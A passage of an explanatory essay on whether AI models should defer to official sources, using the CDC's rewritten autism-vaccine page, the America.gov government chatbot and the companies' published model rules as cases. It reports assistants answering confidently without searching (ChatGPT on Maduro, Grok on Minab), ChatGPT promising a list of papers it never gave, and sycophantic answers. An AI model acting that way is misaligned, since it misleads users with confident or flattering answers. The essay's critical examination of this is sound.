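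Individual cases are good evidence of how a failure happens. When the Tow Center repeated the Maduro question, the results suggested that a search had never run, which an average score would not have revealed. But cases can't show how often assistants fail, or whether people who asked Grok about Minab ended up worse informed than people who scrolled through X without asking.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

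In the Maduro case, officials and the press were right and two assistants were wrong. On vaccines and autism, the CDC moved away from the evidence. Until November 2025, its website stated that studies had shown no link between the two (CIDRAP News, *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*). The new version stated that "'Vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim".

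Political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services changed the CDC's page on autism and vaccines without input from the relevant CDC staff, according to officials quoted in CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. According to KFF Health News, Senator Bill Cassidy, who cast the deciding committee vote to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary, had said he secured a promise that the CDC would keep such statements. The department defended the new page as part of an effort to make public information reflect ongoing scientific inquiry.

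The scientific evidence had not reversed. Larson's formal request that the department correct the page lists studies published from 2002 to 2025 that found no increased risk. The page's new wording also relies on a standard that no study could meet. A very large study can show that any effect of vaccines on autism is tiny at most, but it can't show that the effect is exactly zero. By that standard, any claim that something does not cause autism would be unscientific.

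Almost a year later, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) described an informal test by a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The state had more than 1,000 measles cases that year. ChatGPT cited the CDC's recommendation of two doses and said they were 97% effective, but on autism it followed the research, answering that the best available evidence shows the vaccine doesn't cause it.

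ChatGPT was less helpful when the testers asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks. It said it would separate papers on real adverse effects from contradicted or retracted ones, but then listed no papers. The vaccine does have documented side effects, including rare seizures caused by fever, which ChatGPT mentioned in another answer. A hesitant parent who asks for the evidence and doesn't get it could reasonably suspect that ChatGPT is hiding something.

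Researchers who grade assistants may push them further from the CDC's page. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear), gives the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. It rates an answer that calls the science "complex and still debated" as clearly sycophantic, and one that explains the consensus against a link as well calibrated. An assistant that repeated the CDC's current wording without comment would sound much like the sycophantic answer.

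More conflicts like the one over the autism page are likely. In *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), FactCheck.org found that Kennedy made false, misleading and baseless claims about subjects including autism, vaccination and the use of acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy.

### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, an assistant that promises "simple answers only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that its developers built it with the help of Gemini and Grok. America.gov comes closest to a real test of an assistant that always defers to the government.

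The assistant America.gov soon contradicted President Trump. Trump had said that grocery prices had come way down. America.gov answered that official prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025, citing figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency that measures inflation. Trump had also said the country required "72 jabs" for children, and America.gov explained that the CDC issues guidance to clinicians and doesn't require 72 shots. In response to the claim that tens of thousands of farms went bankrupt under Joe Biden, it cited 139 bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, the part of the law for family farms. That figure excludes farms that filed under other chapters, but including them would still leave the total far below tens of thousands. *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), a wire report published by ABC News, described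 the same pattern on launch day.

That afternoon, America.gov refused to answer the question about grocery prices, but by evening it was answering such questions again. On the first day, it also said that federal assessments had not found enough fraud to change the result of the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that a day later, the chatbot answered the same question by saying it didn't provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". It continued to contradict Trump about inflation. It is not publicly known whether officials changed the chatbot's settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

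In these exchanges, government records correctly contradicted the president. Health questions are harder for America.gov because the government's health information has changed. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reports both right and wrong answers to 37 questions. America.gov's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. If those agencies publish a false claim, an assistant limited to government sources can correct it only by citing another government page that nobody has rewritten yet.

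### Whether assistants should defer to officials

There is a respectable argument that assistants should simply defer to official sources. It depends on four premises.

1. Official sources know more than assistants about the matters they are responsible for.
2. They publish what they know.
3. An assistant can tell what the official position is.
4. An assistant that overrode official sources would be wrong more often than right.

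If all four are true, a user gets better answers from an assistant that always gives the official position.

Officials usually do know more. The US government knew about the raid on Caracas before any reporter did, and an election board knows its own deadline. But an agency's knowledge is held by its staff, and its publications reliably reflect that knowledge only when procedures let staff check them. Appointees bypassed the relevant staff when they rewrote the CDC's autism page, so the page did not reflect the agency's expertise. An assistant can sometimes detect this, for example when a page reverses a long-standing position without citing strong enough new evidence.

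It is less safe to assume that officials publish what they know. Governments have no reason to hide a registration deadline, but in wartime they have many reasons to hide a mistake. The Pentagon was silent about Minab, so there was no official American account to defer to, and the Iranian government had an obvious interest in blaming its enemies. Honest officials can also claim more certainty than they have, as the WHO did about airborne spread of COVID-19 in 2020.

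The official position is often hard to identify. On grocery prices, the president and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, both official sources, gave opposite answers. On Minab, an assistant would have had to choose which country's account to follow. The CDC's autism page had a heading that its own text contradicted. A rule that assistants should defer to official sources therefore also needs a way to rank them. Preferring the agency that holds the data over politicians would have worked for grocery prices but not for autism, because the CDC, which published the page, is the agency that holds the data.

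The assistants had a mixed record when they overrode other sources, depending on the evidence they had. ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture without searching for news of it. Grok dismissed the Minab reports based on a guess about a video. When ChatGPT disagreed with the CDC on autism, it could rely on two decades of published studies by independent researchers. This suggests that an assistant shouldn't override an official source based only on its memory or its impression of an image, but may do so when a large body of independent evidence contradicts that source.

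Overriding an agency is also risky, because it replaces the agency's judgement with the company's, and voters can't remove a company's management. A mistake in one popular assistant could also mislead people in many countries at once. But deferring to a false official claim also does harm. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) cites research suggesting that people are more willing to share a false claim when it is attributed to an authoritative source. So if an assistant repeats the CDC's new wording and correctly attributes it, people may share that wording more than they would if it came from a stranger.

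The argument therefore works well for rules that a public body sets and administers, and for records that career staff keep with little interference. It is much weaker when officials describe their own conduct or politicians have overruled an agency's experts.

### Company rules and the alternatives

The large AI companies don't promise this kind of deference. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should match its confidence to the evidence, even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, models should take an objective point of view and give more weight to positions that reliable sources support. Both documents would permit ChatGPT's answer on autism.

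A user can't tell from such principles which sources count as reliable on a given question, or whether the assistant will consult any source at all. CJR notes that companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search. The assistants apparently answered the Maduro questions without looking for current sources, which goes against the spirit of any sensible sourcing rule.

Following scientific consensus would be a more definite rule. It gives the right answer on autism and protects users when a new government rewrites a page. But someone has to say what the consensus is, and in early 2020 an assistant would probably have looked for it in the WHO's advice. The rule also doesn't help with breaking news, since there is no scientific consensus about who fired a missile yesterday.

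An assistant can also describe the disagreement. This works in the Minab case, where the best answer on 2 March was that Iran blamed the United States and Israel, that neither country had commented, and that nobody had established who was responsible. In the autism case, presenting the CDC and the researchers as two equal sides would wrongly suggest to readers that the question is open.

An assistant can avoid this by also saying how strong each side's case is, as it would have needed to do on airborne spread in 2020. On autism, it could say that many studies have found no link, that the CDC's page has cast doubt on this since November 2025, and that CDC officials said political appointees made the change without consulting the relevant staff. This would prepare a parent for what they will find on the CDC's website. Ross doesn't mention ChatGPT giving any such warning. A parent who checked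 its answer against the CDC's page would find that the two contradicted each other and have no way to tell which had changed.

When asked about breaking news, an assistant should simply say when it last checked. "I haven't searched for today's news" would have been a true and useful reply to WIRED's question on the morning of 3 January.
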